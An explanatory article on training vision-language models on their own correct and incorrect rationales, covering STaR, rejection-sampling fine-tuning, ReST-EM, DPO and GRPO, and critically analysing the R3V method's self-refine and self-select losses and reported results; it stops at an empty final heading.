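# Training Vision-Language Models on Their Own Reasoning, Correct and Incorrect

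## How a vision-language model can be trained on its own reasoning

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. When asked a question about a bar chart, the model can give only the answer, or it can first write out the steps that lead to it, such as identifying the relevant bars, reading their heights and adding them up. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought or a rationale. Rationales tend to help on questions that need calculation or several deductions, and readers can check them.

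A model needs examples to learn to write good rationales, but image questions rarely come with any. In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute the shortage to how people annotate. Asked how many food items a bar graph shows, an annotator counts the bars and writes "14", because writing out the count would take far longer. Direct answers in their data usually have fewer than 5 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while rationales for the same questions cluster around 100. In *Vision-Language Models Can Self-Improve Reasoning via Reflection*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that ordinary web text gives text-only models plenty of worked reasoning to learn from, but little of it concerns images. Paying people to write the missing rationales is expensive.

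One way to fill the gap is distillation, in which a different and usually larger model, the teacher, writes rationales and the smaller model trains on them. For *LLaVA-CoT* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 100,000 responses, each divided into a summary, a caption, a reasoning part and a conclusion. A Llama model with 11 billion parameters then learned to imitate them.

In self-training, the model learns from rationales it writes itself for the training questions, instead of from the teacher's text. Rationales that end in the short answer already given in the dataset are called correct-answer rationales, and the rest are wrong-answer rationales. Because this sorting checks only the final answer, a correct-answer rationale may contain bad steps and a wrong-answer rationale may contain good ones. In the simplest version, the model trains only on the correct-answer rationales.

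Because the answer key comes from outside the model, a training loop that relies on it may not count as "self-evolving". Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, divides such loops into generating experience, getting feedback and updating the model, and reserves the term for loops in which the system supplies its own goals, feedback or update rule. Some recent methods qualify because they replace the answer key with a majority vote among the model's own answers. A loop with a fixed question set and a fixed key would not qualify, even though the model writes all of its training text.

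### The STaR loop

Most of the methods descend from the Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*). Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested it on GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters. Its training loop runs as follows.

1. Put a handful of worked examples (about ten) in front of each training question, and have the model write one rationale and an answer.
2. Compare the answer with the answer key, and keep the rationale if the two match.
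3. For each question that the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write a new rationale. Keep it if it ends in the right answer, but delete the hint from the stored example.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Generate new rationales with the fine-tuned model, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

Step 3 is optional. Zelikman and colleagues call it rationalization, and they added it because without it the model gets no training signal from the questions it fails and eventually stops solving new ones. The hint is deleted before training, so the model trains as if it had found the answer unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, STaR reached 68.8% without the hints and 72.5% with them, while GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone reached 60.0%. On grade-school word problems the hints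 made little difference, with 10.1% without them and 10.7% with them.

A model given the answer as a hint can reach it even when its reasoning is wrong. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, dropped rationalization after preliminary experiments in which it produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. With images, the model can also make up what it observes. If its prompt contains the answer "14", it can write that the chart shows 14 bars without having counted any.

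The loop also needs a model that already succeeds more often than chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition. Many open vision-language models of 2024 also wrote poor rationales, so experiments on them often begin with a warm-up, a first round of fine-tuning that gets the model to write rationales at all. The warm-up text may come from a teacher model. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, used a small set of rationales written by GPT-4o, so their method starts with distillation and then uses self-training in its main loop.

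### Sampling many attempts, once or repeatedly

STaR generates one attempt per question in each round, choosing the most probable token at every step. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) instead generated up to 100 attempts per question in one pass, sampling tokens with some randomness. They discarded attempts with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, removed near-duplicates, and fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the remaining attempts and the original human-written solutions. They called this method rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

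Removing duplicates shows how much training data a model's correct solutions provide. A strong model that keeps producing the same solutions to familiar questions gains little from training on them. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters produced 53.3 correct attempts per question, of which only 5.25 used different calculations, and training on its own solutions raised its accuracy on the word problems from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter version was right far more often, 88.7 times in 100, but it produced only 2.78 distinct solutions per question, and its accuracy did not improve (54.6% before training, 54.5% after).

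ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, repeats the procedure over several rounds. Each round has a Generate step, which samples and filters, and an Improve step, which fine-tunes on the samples that pass the filter. (The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates in the same way.) Every Improve step starts again from the base model and trains it on data generated by the newest model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning amounts to one round of ReST-EM.

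| Method | Attempts per question | Answer shown after a failure | Rounds | Fine-tuning starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | one | optional | many | the original model, every round |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | up to 100 | no | one | the pre-trained model |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | no | several | the base model, every round |

Extra rounds did only slightly better than a larger first batch when Singh and colleagues compared them on MATH, a set of competition problems. One round with three times the usual number of samples gave 40.3%, against 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. On a smaller set of programming problems, a second round lowered test accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting. Restarting from the base model, rather than continuing from the previous round's model, had a clearer benefit. Performance on the training task was about the same, but the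 gains carried over much better to a separate programming test. Others do continue from the latest model, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) call iterative RFT in *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning*.

Rejection sampling is still used. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, was trained with it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the earlier stage generated rationales, and a clean pre-training checkpoint was then trained on the roughly one million that passed filtering.

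### The training losses

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a target text. For a kept rationale it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(I,x,y)\in\mathcal{D}^+}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I).$$

Here $I$ is the image, $x$ is the question, and $y$ is the model's output, which consists of the rationale followed by the answer. $\mathcal{D}^+$ is the set of kept examples. The output has $|y|$ tokens, where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The image and question appear only as conditions, so the model is trained to produce its own text, not to reproduce the question. The formula doesn't include rationales that end in wrong answers.

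Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised for human preferences between two responses, does use one. In self-training the answer key can stand in for the human judge: for the same image and question, an output with the right answer beats an output with the wrong one. With the image written in, as Zhang and colleagues have it, the loss is

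$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,I)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,I)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset, $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy (Zhang and colleagues used 0.1). At the start both ratios equal 1, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio for the preferred output rises relative to the ratio for the rejected one.

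A training step therefore pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so it can fall while both become less likely. Training also pushes against the whole rationale in $y_l$, including any correct steps.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on text-only mathematics. For each question, the current model writes a group of outputs, and each output $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, or $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$. Training then raises the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in outputs with a negative one. For example,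 if two of eight outputs are right, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the right ones each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the training stable. Because GRPO compares rewards with the group's mean, it doesn't need the second network that PPO, an older method, trains to predict rewards. If all eight outputs are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

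### Filtering as reinforcement learning

Filtered fine-tuning looks like plain imitation, but it is a close relative of reinforcement learning. Let the reward $R(y)$ be 1 if the answer in $y$ matches the key and 0 otherwise. The average reward on one question,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,I)\,R(y),$$

is then just the probability that a sampled attempt is right. To increase it, one follows its gradient. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$,

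$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,I)\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j:\,R(y_j)=1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,I),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are $N$ attempts freshly sampled from the current model. This is the policy gradient, and the sum on the right runs only over the right attempts because the reward multiplies every other term by zero. Up to the factor $1/N$ it is also the gradient of the fine-tuning loss on the kept rationales with its sign reversed. A step down the loss is a step up in accuracy.

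Zelikman and colleagues themselves interpreted STaR this way, but noted that STaR is only an approximation. The match is exact for the first update on fresh samples. Later updates use samples from an earlier version of the model, and removing duplicates or capping the number of rationales per question also changes how much weight each rationale gets.

Leaving out the wrong attempts can avoid a source of instability in training. Log-probability has a maximum of zero but no minimum, so a loss that rewards the model for making some text less likely can keep decreasing without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR and ReST-EM among the methods that avoid this problem by dropping negative examples, and attributes their stability to that choice.

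A wrong attempt can also have a nonzero weight. Subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward gives wrong attempts a weight of $-b$ and right ones $1-b$. The expected gradient stays the same because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. The group mean in GRPO plays much the same role as $b$. With fresh samples, then, weighting wrong attempts this way doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it can make the gradient estimate less noisy, which matters a lot when each question gets only a few attempts.

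*DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning worked better with constantly refreshed samples than with samples from the initial model, and GRPO beat both versions. The paper credits GRPO's lead to its graded treatment of right and wrong responses. However, the comparison is confounded because GRPO took its rewards from a trained reward model, while the other methods checked the answers.

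### Easy questions and lucky guesses

The answer filter skews the training data in two ways that a little arithmetic makes plain.

Suppose a dataset has 500 easy questions, which the model solves with probability 0.6 per attempt, and 500 hard ones, which it solves with probability 0.02. The model makes three attempts at each question. The easy questions yield about $500\times3\times0.6=900$ kept rationales and the hard ones about $500\times3\times0.02=30$. The easy questions, which the model can mostly solve already, therefore supply 97% of the training data despite being half of the dataset.

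A common measure, pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. For a question with success probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With three attempts, that chance is 94% for an easy question and 6% for a hard one, so around 470 of the 500 hard questions are missing from the training set.

Sampling more improves coverage, raising the chance of at least one correct rationale for a hard question to about 48% at 32 attempts. But the ratio of easy to hard rationales stays at thirty to one, with 9,600 easy and 320 hard. Singh and colleagues therefore kept at most 10 solutions per question. In this example the cap would cut the easy rationales to about 5,000 and leave the hard ones almost untouched, raising the hard questions' share from 3% to 6%. GRPO has a related problem, since 85% of groups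 of eight attempts at a hard question would contain no success and so provide no signal.

Pass@k also helps to distinguish between solving questions the model never solved before and more reliably solving those it used to solve occasionally. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO improved the majority vote over many samples but not pass@k, which suggests greater reliability. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested, usually most at $k=1$. The two results come from different models and methods, so they do not show whether filtering or GRPO does more to expand the range of questions a model can solve.

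The other distortion comes from lucky guesses. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20% of four-option questions, always getting those right, and guesses on the other 80%. A quarter of the guesses are correct, which adds another 20%, so the model scores 40% and half of the rationales that pass the filter reached the right answer by chance. Checking answers against the key can't separate these from the sound rationales, so fine-tuning reinforces both equally. If the model reasoned soundly on half of the questions, only a fifth of the rationales that passed would be lucky. The problem is therefore worst for weak models, which most need the training.

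Guesses often do better than chance. On CommonsenseQA, where blind guessing gets 20%, Zelikman and colleagues note that simple tricks, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, get about 30%. They list questions that are easy to get right by chance, such as yes-or-no questions, as a limit of STaR. For image questions, *MMMU-Pro* (2024) found that text-only models can answer some items in a popular test without the picture, and that models also exploit patterns among the answer options. When a model answers in these ways, its rationale may describe an image that played no part in the answer.

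Lucky guesses are much less of a problem for questions with a free numerical answer, because a random number is rarely right. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* uses another remedy, favouring questions on which the sampled attempts reach the same answer, on the view that lucky guesses will differ from one another. This works against random guesses but does little against a shortcut that leads to the same option each time. It also favours easy questions, which makes the first imbalance worse.

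### What to do with the wrong attempts

In the first example, the filter rejects about 2,070 of the 3,000 attempts. The simplest policy is to discard them, as STaR does. Cheng and colleagues put a rationale that led to a wrong answer back into the prompt for the model to correct or compare with other attempts. DPO uses such a rationale as the rejected response in a preference pair. Another option is to cut the rationale off before its first mistake and have the model continue from there.

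Six benchmarks recur in experiments on these choices:

- **ChartQA**, by Masry, Do and colleagues (2022), in *ChartQA*, has 9,600 human-written and 23,100 machine-generated questions about charts, many of which call for arithmetic.
- **GeoQA**, from *GeoQA* (2021), has 4,998 geometry problems from Chinese middle-school exams, with 754 in the test set.
- **Geometry3K**, from *Inter-GPS* (2021), has 3,002 problems from two high-school textbooks, and *GeoFocus* (2026) points out that most of the information needed to solve them is in the diagram.
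- **MathVista**, from *MathVista* (2023), has 6,141 examples of mathematical reasoning over many kinds of image.
- **MMMU**, by Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, has about 11,500 college-level questions from 30 subjects, and is the test in which *MMMU-Pro* found the shortcuts.
- **M3CoT** has 11,459 multi-step problems in science, mathematics and common sense, according to *AIM-CoT* (2025), and its makers removed questions that a model could solve without the image, as *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) explains.

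## R3V: learning to correct and compare wrong rationales

R3V is Cheng and colleagues' method for training a model to correct its wrong attempts and compare them with others. The letters come from "reflect", "rationales", "reasoning" and "vision". The paper came out in October 2024 and appeared at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025.

R3V's scores are now outdated. The main experiments use Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5, two open models from 2023, and the best result on MathVista is 35.8%. The smallest model in *InternVL3* (2025), a later open family, has 1 billion parameters and scored 47.2% even before its preference training. The comparisons between training methods are less dated, because Cheng and colleagues ran them on the same base models with the same settings.

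### Three losses

R3V trains one model on a mixture of three tasks. In the first, which comes from STaR, the model gets an image and a question and learns to write a rationale that reaches the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues added the other two, self-refine and self-select.

In self-refine, the model sees the image, the question and one of its own wrong attempts, and the target is a right attempt at the same question. One example in the paper shows a timetable for tour boats. Hayley has just missed the 9:45 boat at Sea Town, and the question asks how long she has to wait for the next one. The model's attempt finds the next boat correctly, at 10:15, but gives the difference as 15 minutes and picks option B. This attempt goes into the prompt with an instruction to judge it and improve it. The target rationale subtracts 9:45 from 10:15, gets 30 minutes and picks option C. With $y^+$ for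 the right attempt and $y^-$ for the wrong one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REF}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(I,x,y^+,y^-)}\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid y^-,x,I).$$

In self-select, the prompt contains three attempts at the same question, at least one of them right, and the target is the answer alone. The paper's example asks for the shallowest point on a map that shows depth by colour. Two of the attempts pick option C and the third picks D, which is right, so a majority vote would fail here. With $a^*$ for the answer in the key and $y^1,y^2,y^3$ for the candidates, the loss is

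$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEL}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(I,x,a^*,y^1,y^2,y^3)}\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid y^1,y^2,y^3,x,I).$$

The full loss is the unweighted sum $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{REF}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEL}}$. Cheng and colleagues consider the three tasks progressively harder: picking the right answer from several candidates, correcting a flawed rationale, and writing a good one from scratch.

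Neither new loss trains the model to imitate a wrong attempt. The wrong text appears to the right of the bar, as input, and only the tokens to the left are targets. Training also doesn't lower the probability of the wrong text, whereas DPO would lower it even for the step that found the 10:15 boat.

Each task leaves something untrained, though. The self-refine instruction asks the model to judge whether an attempt is correct, but every training example starts from a wrong one. A model could reach a low loss by always changing the answer, and would then make correct answers wrong if used to check them. R3V avoids this problem by using only the self-select prompt after training. The self-select target is a bare answer, so no training text shows how to compare two rationales. Whatever comparison the model learns happens inside the network, where readers can't check it.

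### One round of training

The full procedure needs the training questions with their short answers, a small set of rationales written by GPT-4o, and the base model. It runs for four or five rounds, depending on the task.

1. Fine-tune the base model on the current training set. In the first round this set contains only the short answers and the GPT-4o rationales, so the first round is the warm-up.
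2. Have the resulting model write three attempts at every training question.
3. Sort the attempts with the answer key and add them to a pool of right attempts and a pool of wrong ones. Both pools also keep the attempts from earlier rounds.
4. For each question, take the most recent attempts from the pools and build new examples. A right attempt gives a fine-tuning example, and a right one with a wrong one gives a self-refine example. One right and two wrong attempts give a self-select example, and so do two right and one wrong.
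5. Combine the new examples with the short answers and the GPT-4o rationales, and return to step 1.

Like ReST-EM, R3V restarts training from the base model in every round and carries progress forward only through the data. The GPT-4o rationales stay in the training set throughout, so the main R3V models are still partly distilled from GPT-4o in the final round.

Keeping one right attempt per question weakens the bias towards easy questions. In the earlier example of 500 easy questions (success probability 0.6) and 500 hard ones (0.02), about 468 easy and 29 hard questions have a right attempt in the pool after three attempts at each, so hard questions supply 6% of the fine-tuning rationales. After twelve attempts, if the model did not improve, the numbers would be about 500 and 108, and hard questions would supply 18%. Questions the model never solves still contribute their short answers.

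The pools also matter for self-refine and self-select. Once a model solves a question on every attempt, fresh sampling yields no wrong attempts. The pool still holds failures from earlier rounds, so the question can keep supplying training examples for both tasks. However, these failures come from a weaker version of the model and may not resemble its current mistakes.

### The main results

Cheng and colleagues trained and tested on ChartQA, GeoQA, M3CoT, TabMWP, CLEVR-Math and MiniWob. TabMWP has school-level word problems about tables. CLEVR-Math asks for simple arithmetic about scenes of geometric objects, such as how many remain after someone removes a few. In MiniWob, the model sees a simulated web page and writes Python code that clicks and types until it completes a task. MiniWob has no answer key in the usual sense, so Cheng and colleagues sorted the attempts by whether the simulated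 page reported success or failure.

The table gives Qwen-VL's accuracy, in per cent, after four kinds of training. "Short answers" means fine-tuning on the training questions and answers without rationales. "Distilled" is the warm-up model that STaR and R3V both start from. The last column is R3V's relative gain over the distilled model, calculated from the scores.

| Task | Training questions | GPT-4o rationales | Short answers | Distilled | STaR | R3V | Gain over distilled |
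|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabMWP | 23,059 | 1,000 | 66.00 | 62.30 | 77.84 | 83.27 | 34% |
| ChartQA | 7,398 | 800 | 46.64 | 46.72 | 53.60 | 57.36 | 23% |
| CLEVR-Math | 10,000 | 1,000 | 65.20 | 51.83 | 61.45 | 68.81 | 33% |
| GeoQA | 3,499 | 536 | 33.03 | 31.43 | 34.08 | 39.25 | 25% |
| M3CoT | 7,973 | 936 | 48.96 | 47.41 | 50.47 | 54.66 | 15% |
| MiniWob | – | 550 | – | 51.11 | 78.22 | 82.89 | 62% |
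| Average of all six | | | – | 48.47 | 59.28 | 64.37 | 33% |
| Average without MiniWob | | | 51.97 | 47.94 | 55.49 | 60.67 | 27% |

R3V scores highest on every task. STaR adds 10.8 points to the distilled model's average, and R3V adds another 5.1. The order is the same for LLaVA-1.5, where the distilled model averages 45.24, STaR 55.81 and R3V 59.03.

On the five tasks other than MiniWob, GPT-4o averages 70.62 and Qwen-VL with R3V averages 60.67, a gap of about ten points. The averages listed in the paper differ by only about six points because R3V's includes MiniWob and GPT-4o's does not, although GPT-4o scored 98.50 on it. GPT-4o also had no training on these datasets.

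*Learn to Think* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) retested R3V on two Qwen2.5-VL models. R3V's lead over STaR after three rounds shrank to about one point on the smaller model and three on the larger.

### Testing the headline of 23% to 60%

Cheng and colleagues report in their abstract that R3V improves on the distilled models by 23% to 60% in relative terms, but the range in their scores is wider. Qwen-VL's gains run from 15% on M3CoT to 62% on MiniWob, and LLaVA-1.5 gains 18% on M3CoT and 19% on ChartQA. The relative percentages look large partly because the starting scores are low. For example, the 25% gain on GeoQA is a rise of 7.8 points, from 31.43 to 39.25.

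The choice of baseline matters more than the range. GPT-4o wrote 536 to 1,000 rationales per task, covering 4% to 15% of the training questions on the five tasks with a fixed training set, while self-training used all the questions. On TabMWP, three attempts per question over four rounds come to about 277,000 attempts, compared with 1,000 rationales from GPT-4o. R3V also starts from the distilled model and keeps GPT-4o's rationales in its training data, so it trains on everything the baseline does and much more.

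This comparison does show that continuing with self-training after the warm-up is worthwhile for someone who can afford a thousand teacher rationales and has short answers for thousands more questions. It doesn't show whether a model learns as much from its own rationales as from the same number written by a stronger model. Testing that would require training the distilled model on GPT-4o rationales for the whole training set, which Cheng and colleagues did not do. They used fewer than 5,000 teacher rationales across all six tasks. Other projects, including LLaVA-CoT, used far more. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MMVistaReason*, collected about 528,000 from three Qwen3.5 teachers.

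Fine-tuning on short answers is a better baseline for some purposes, because it uses the same questions and answer key as self-training and needs no teacher. It is also a stronger one, with Qwen-VL averaging 51.97 over the five shared tasks, compared with 47.94 after distillation. The warm-up model was also trained on the short answers, yet on four of the five tasks it did worse when writing out its reasoning than the short-answer model did when answering directly. On CLEVR-Math the difference was more than 13 points.

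With Qwen-VL, R3V averages 8.7 points more than training on short answers (60.67 against 51.97), a relative gain of about 17%. The gain is largest on TabMWP, at 17.3 points, and smallest on CLEVR-Math, at 3.6. STaR gains only 3.5 points on average, and on CLEVR-Math it scores below the short-answer model, which writes no reasoning. With LLaVA-1.5, R3V beats short answers by 5.8 points on average and STaR by 2.7. Self-training therefore still helps against this stronger baseline, though for Qwen-VL the gain is about two thirds of its apparent size, and R3V beats short answers on every task with both models. R3V requires far more computation than training on short answers, since each round involves new attempts at every question and another training run.

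### What each part contributes

Cheng and colleagues removed one component at a time from the Qwen-VL version. All averages cover the six tasks.

| Version | Average | Loss against full R3V |
|---|---|---|
| Full R3V | 64.37 | – |
| Without self-refine | 62.50 | 1.87 |
| Without self-select | 60.78 | 3.59 |
| Without iteration | 60.64 | 3.73 |
| STaR | 59.28 | 5.09 |

Self-select contributes about twice as much as self-refine. On M3CoT, it accounts for nearly all of R3V's advantage over STaR. Without self-select, the score is 50.69, barely above STaR's 50.47, while removing self-refine lowers the score by only 0.35 points. Self-refine matters most on CLEVR-Math, where removing it lowers the score by 4.3 points, though removing self-select lowers it even more. In these tests, the model answers in a single attempt and never sees a set of candidates, so self-select improves the rationales or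 answers that the model writes directly.

In the version without iteration, the warm-up model wrote all twelve attempts per question in one pass, instead of three in each of four rounds, and was then trained on them with all three losses. The number of attempts stayed the same, so the drop of 3.73 points measures the benefit of sampling from a model that has improved between rounds. Singh and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on text-only mathematics. The warm-up may explain the difference. A distilled Qwen-VL gets more than half of the test questions wrong and writes many poor rationales, so a second round has much better ones to train on than the first.

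Even without iteration, R3V scored higher than STaR did after all its rounds (60.64 against 59.28). On these tasks, using the wrong attempts helped slightly more than repeating the loop on the right ones.

Longer training could also explain R3V's advantage over STaR. In R3V, a question with both right and wrong attempts can supply up to four new examples per round, only one of which is an ordinary fine-tuning example. Both methods train for three epochs (passes over the data), so R3V makes more updates. Giving STaR the same number of updates would have separated the effect of the new tasks from that of longer training. The ablations narrow the possibilities a little, since removing self-select and removing self-refine have different effects on different tasks, but removing either one also shortens training.

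### Why DPO added almost nothing

Cheng and colleagues also tried DPO, a more direct way to learn from mistakes. When they added it to STaR on LLaVA-1.5, the reported average rose from 55.81 to 55.90, though the six task scores behind the second figure average 55.98. GeoQA improved by 2.8 points and TabMWP by 0.9, but the other four tasks got slightly worse. R3V averaged 59.03 with the same base model.

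They trace the failure to the quality of the preferred rationales. For each task, they sampled 100 rationales that Qwen-VL wrote during self-training and that reached the right answer, then labelled each by hand as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Depending on the task, only 8% to 70% were fully correct. Rationales from text-only logic and mathematics datasets had far fewer errors.

A GeoQA problem from the paper shows how a bad rationale passes the filter. A circle has centre O and a chord AB, angle OBA is 40°, and the task is to find angle C, where C is a point on the circle. OA and OB are both radii, so angle OAB is also 40°. The angle at the centre is therefore 100°, and angle C is half of that, 50°. The model's rationale gives angle OBA as 40° but then gives the same angle, written as ABO, as 90°. The model subtracts 40° from 90° and picks the correct option, 50°.

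Suppose DPO pairs this contradictory rationale with an attempt that correctly finds the 100° angle at the centre but doesn't halve it. Because only the contradictory rationale's final answer matches the answer key, DPO raises the probability of its entire text relative to the attempt with better geometry. When a large share of pairs look like this, they contain little consistent difference in reasoning for the model to learn from.

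This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the manual check covered rationales from Qwen-VL while the DPO experiment used LLaVA-1.5. A direct test would be to rerun DPO on pairs whose preferred rationales had passed the manual check and see whether the gain returned.

R3V is also affected by noise in the rationales. Cheng and colleagues argue that their method avoids encouraging faulty solutions, yet two of its three losses have a full correct-answer rationale as their target. If 8% of those rationales are sound, the model is also being trained to write the 92% that aren't. Only self-select has a clean target, the answer from the key. That fits the ablations, where self-select helped more than self-refine, although the paper doesn't test whether the clean target is the reason. In the depth-map example, even the winning candidate contradicts itself by stating that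 deeper colours mean shallower depths and then picking a point because its colour is lighter. Self-select doesn't train the model to reproduce that reasoning.

Later work shows that preference training can succeed with pairs made in the same way. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, also sorted sampled attempts by their final answers. They collected about 2.5 million such pairs, along with 750,000 for questions without a clear answer. They too found that DPO alone could produce unreasonable rationales and repetitive text. Their remedy, mixed preference optimization, adds two losses to DPO. One is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred output, which guards against both outputs becoming less likely. The other scores each output as good or bad independently of its partner. With this method, InternVL2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter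 model, improved from 58.3% to 67.0% on MathVista. In *InternVL3*, the same method raised the average over seven reasoning benchmarks for all seven model sizes, by between 0.5 and 4.5 points.

Noisy rationales therefore don't rule out learning from preference pairs with images. The LLaVA-1.5 result may have more to do with using plain DPO on a weak model with a small dataset. The successful recipe changed the losses, the amount of data and the base model together, so we can't tell which of these changes LLaVA-1.5 needed. The recipe may also have included some distillation, since the attempts came from the whole InternVL2 family and the 8-billion-parameter model could have trained on the output of larger models in that family.

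### Choosing among attempts at test time

Self-select also lets the model use more computation on a new question. The model writes several attempts, reads them together in a self-select prompt and gives a final answer. Cheng and colleagues call this test-time selection. With three attempts, test-time selection beat both a single attempt and a majority vote on all six tasks.

Majority voting can leave a lot of room for improvement. Suppose a model solves a question with probability 0.4 per attempt and always makes the same mistake otherwise. A majority of three attempts is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. At least one of the three is right 78% of the time, which is the accuracy a perfect selector would reach. A real selector should fall somewhere below that. The self-select training data are suited to teaching the model to do better than voting, because the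 right answer is in the majority on some questions and in the minority on others, where counting votes fails.

On TabMWP and CLEVR-Math, test-time selection improved with more attempts, and stayed ahead of voting, until it levelled off. Cheng and colleagues attribute the plateau to the models' limited input length and ability. The method has to fit every candidate into a single prompt, which voting doesn't require. Selection may also suffer because the training prompts always contain at least one right attempt and at least one wrong one, whereas the candidates for a hard new question may all be wrong.

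Open models seem to need some training before they can choose well among their own answers. *RVG-Bench* (2026), a test of finding the right moment in a video, had models write up to ten candidates and pick the most reliable. Gemini-3-Pro improved from 44.4 to 50.0 on a measure of overlap with the true time span, while the open models didn't improve reliably. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) reports that open models gain most reliably when something outside the model verifies their answers, and that repeated refinement often makes them worse. The finding about refinement is a good reason for R3V to leave its self-refine prompt out of the test.

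The wording of a checking prompt can matter as well. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-3B judge its own answers and try again when it judged them wrong. When they changed only the checking prompt, accuracy on a general set of image questions ranged from 47.2% to 52.4%. No prompt was best on all three of their test sets. R3V trains the model on its selection prompt, which may make the wording matter less, but Cheng and colleagues didn't vary the prompt.

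Zhu and colleagues also included R3V as a baseline for their own method, and it raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score on five tests from 55.11 to 60.12. That figure needs caution because, elsewhere in the paper, the scores for models trained with GRPO alone match those of the untrained models to two decimal places on every test, which suggests an error in at least one of the two sets of results.

### Outside the training tasks

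For an out-of-distribution test, Cheng and colleagues pooled the rationales that R3V had generated on its training tasks and continued training Qwen-VL on them. They then tested the model on MMMU, MathVista and VCR, a set of commonsense questions about images. They trained the comparison model only on the GPT-4o rationales.

| Qwen-VL version | MMMU | MathVista | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.44 | 29.1 | 34.02 |
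| GPT-4o rationales | 33.67 | 32.7 | 45.39 |
| R3V rationales | 35.63 | 35.10 | 50.23 |
| R3V rationales, test-time selection | 38.48 | 35.80 | 51.78 |

R3V beat distillation by 2.0, 2.4 and 4.8 points on the other benchmarks, much less than its 15.9-point lead on the training tasks. Before any self-training, the few thousand GPT-4o rationales had already produced between 60% and 70% of R3V's total gain over the untrained model on each benchmark.

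MathVista is also a weaker test of transfer than MMMU or VCR, because many of its questions come from existing datasets, including ChartQA, TabMWP and CLEVR-Math. Since the experiment has no STaR version, it can't show whether the self-refine and self-select examples helped here or whether more rationales with correct answers would have worked as well.

Test-time selection helped on all three benchmarks, and most on MMMU, where it added 2.9 points. The model was not trained to select among answers to these questions, so the skill extends beyond the six original tasks. Only the last row uses several attempts per question, which makes the comparison with the other rows uneven. A majority vote with the distilled model would have been a fairer comparison.

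### A run without a teacher

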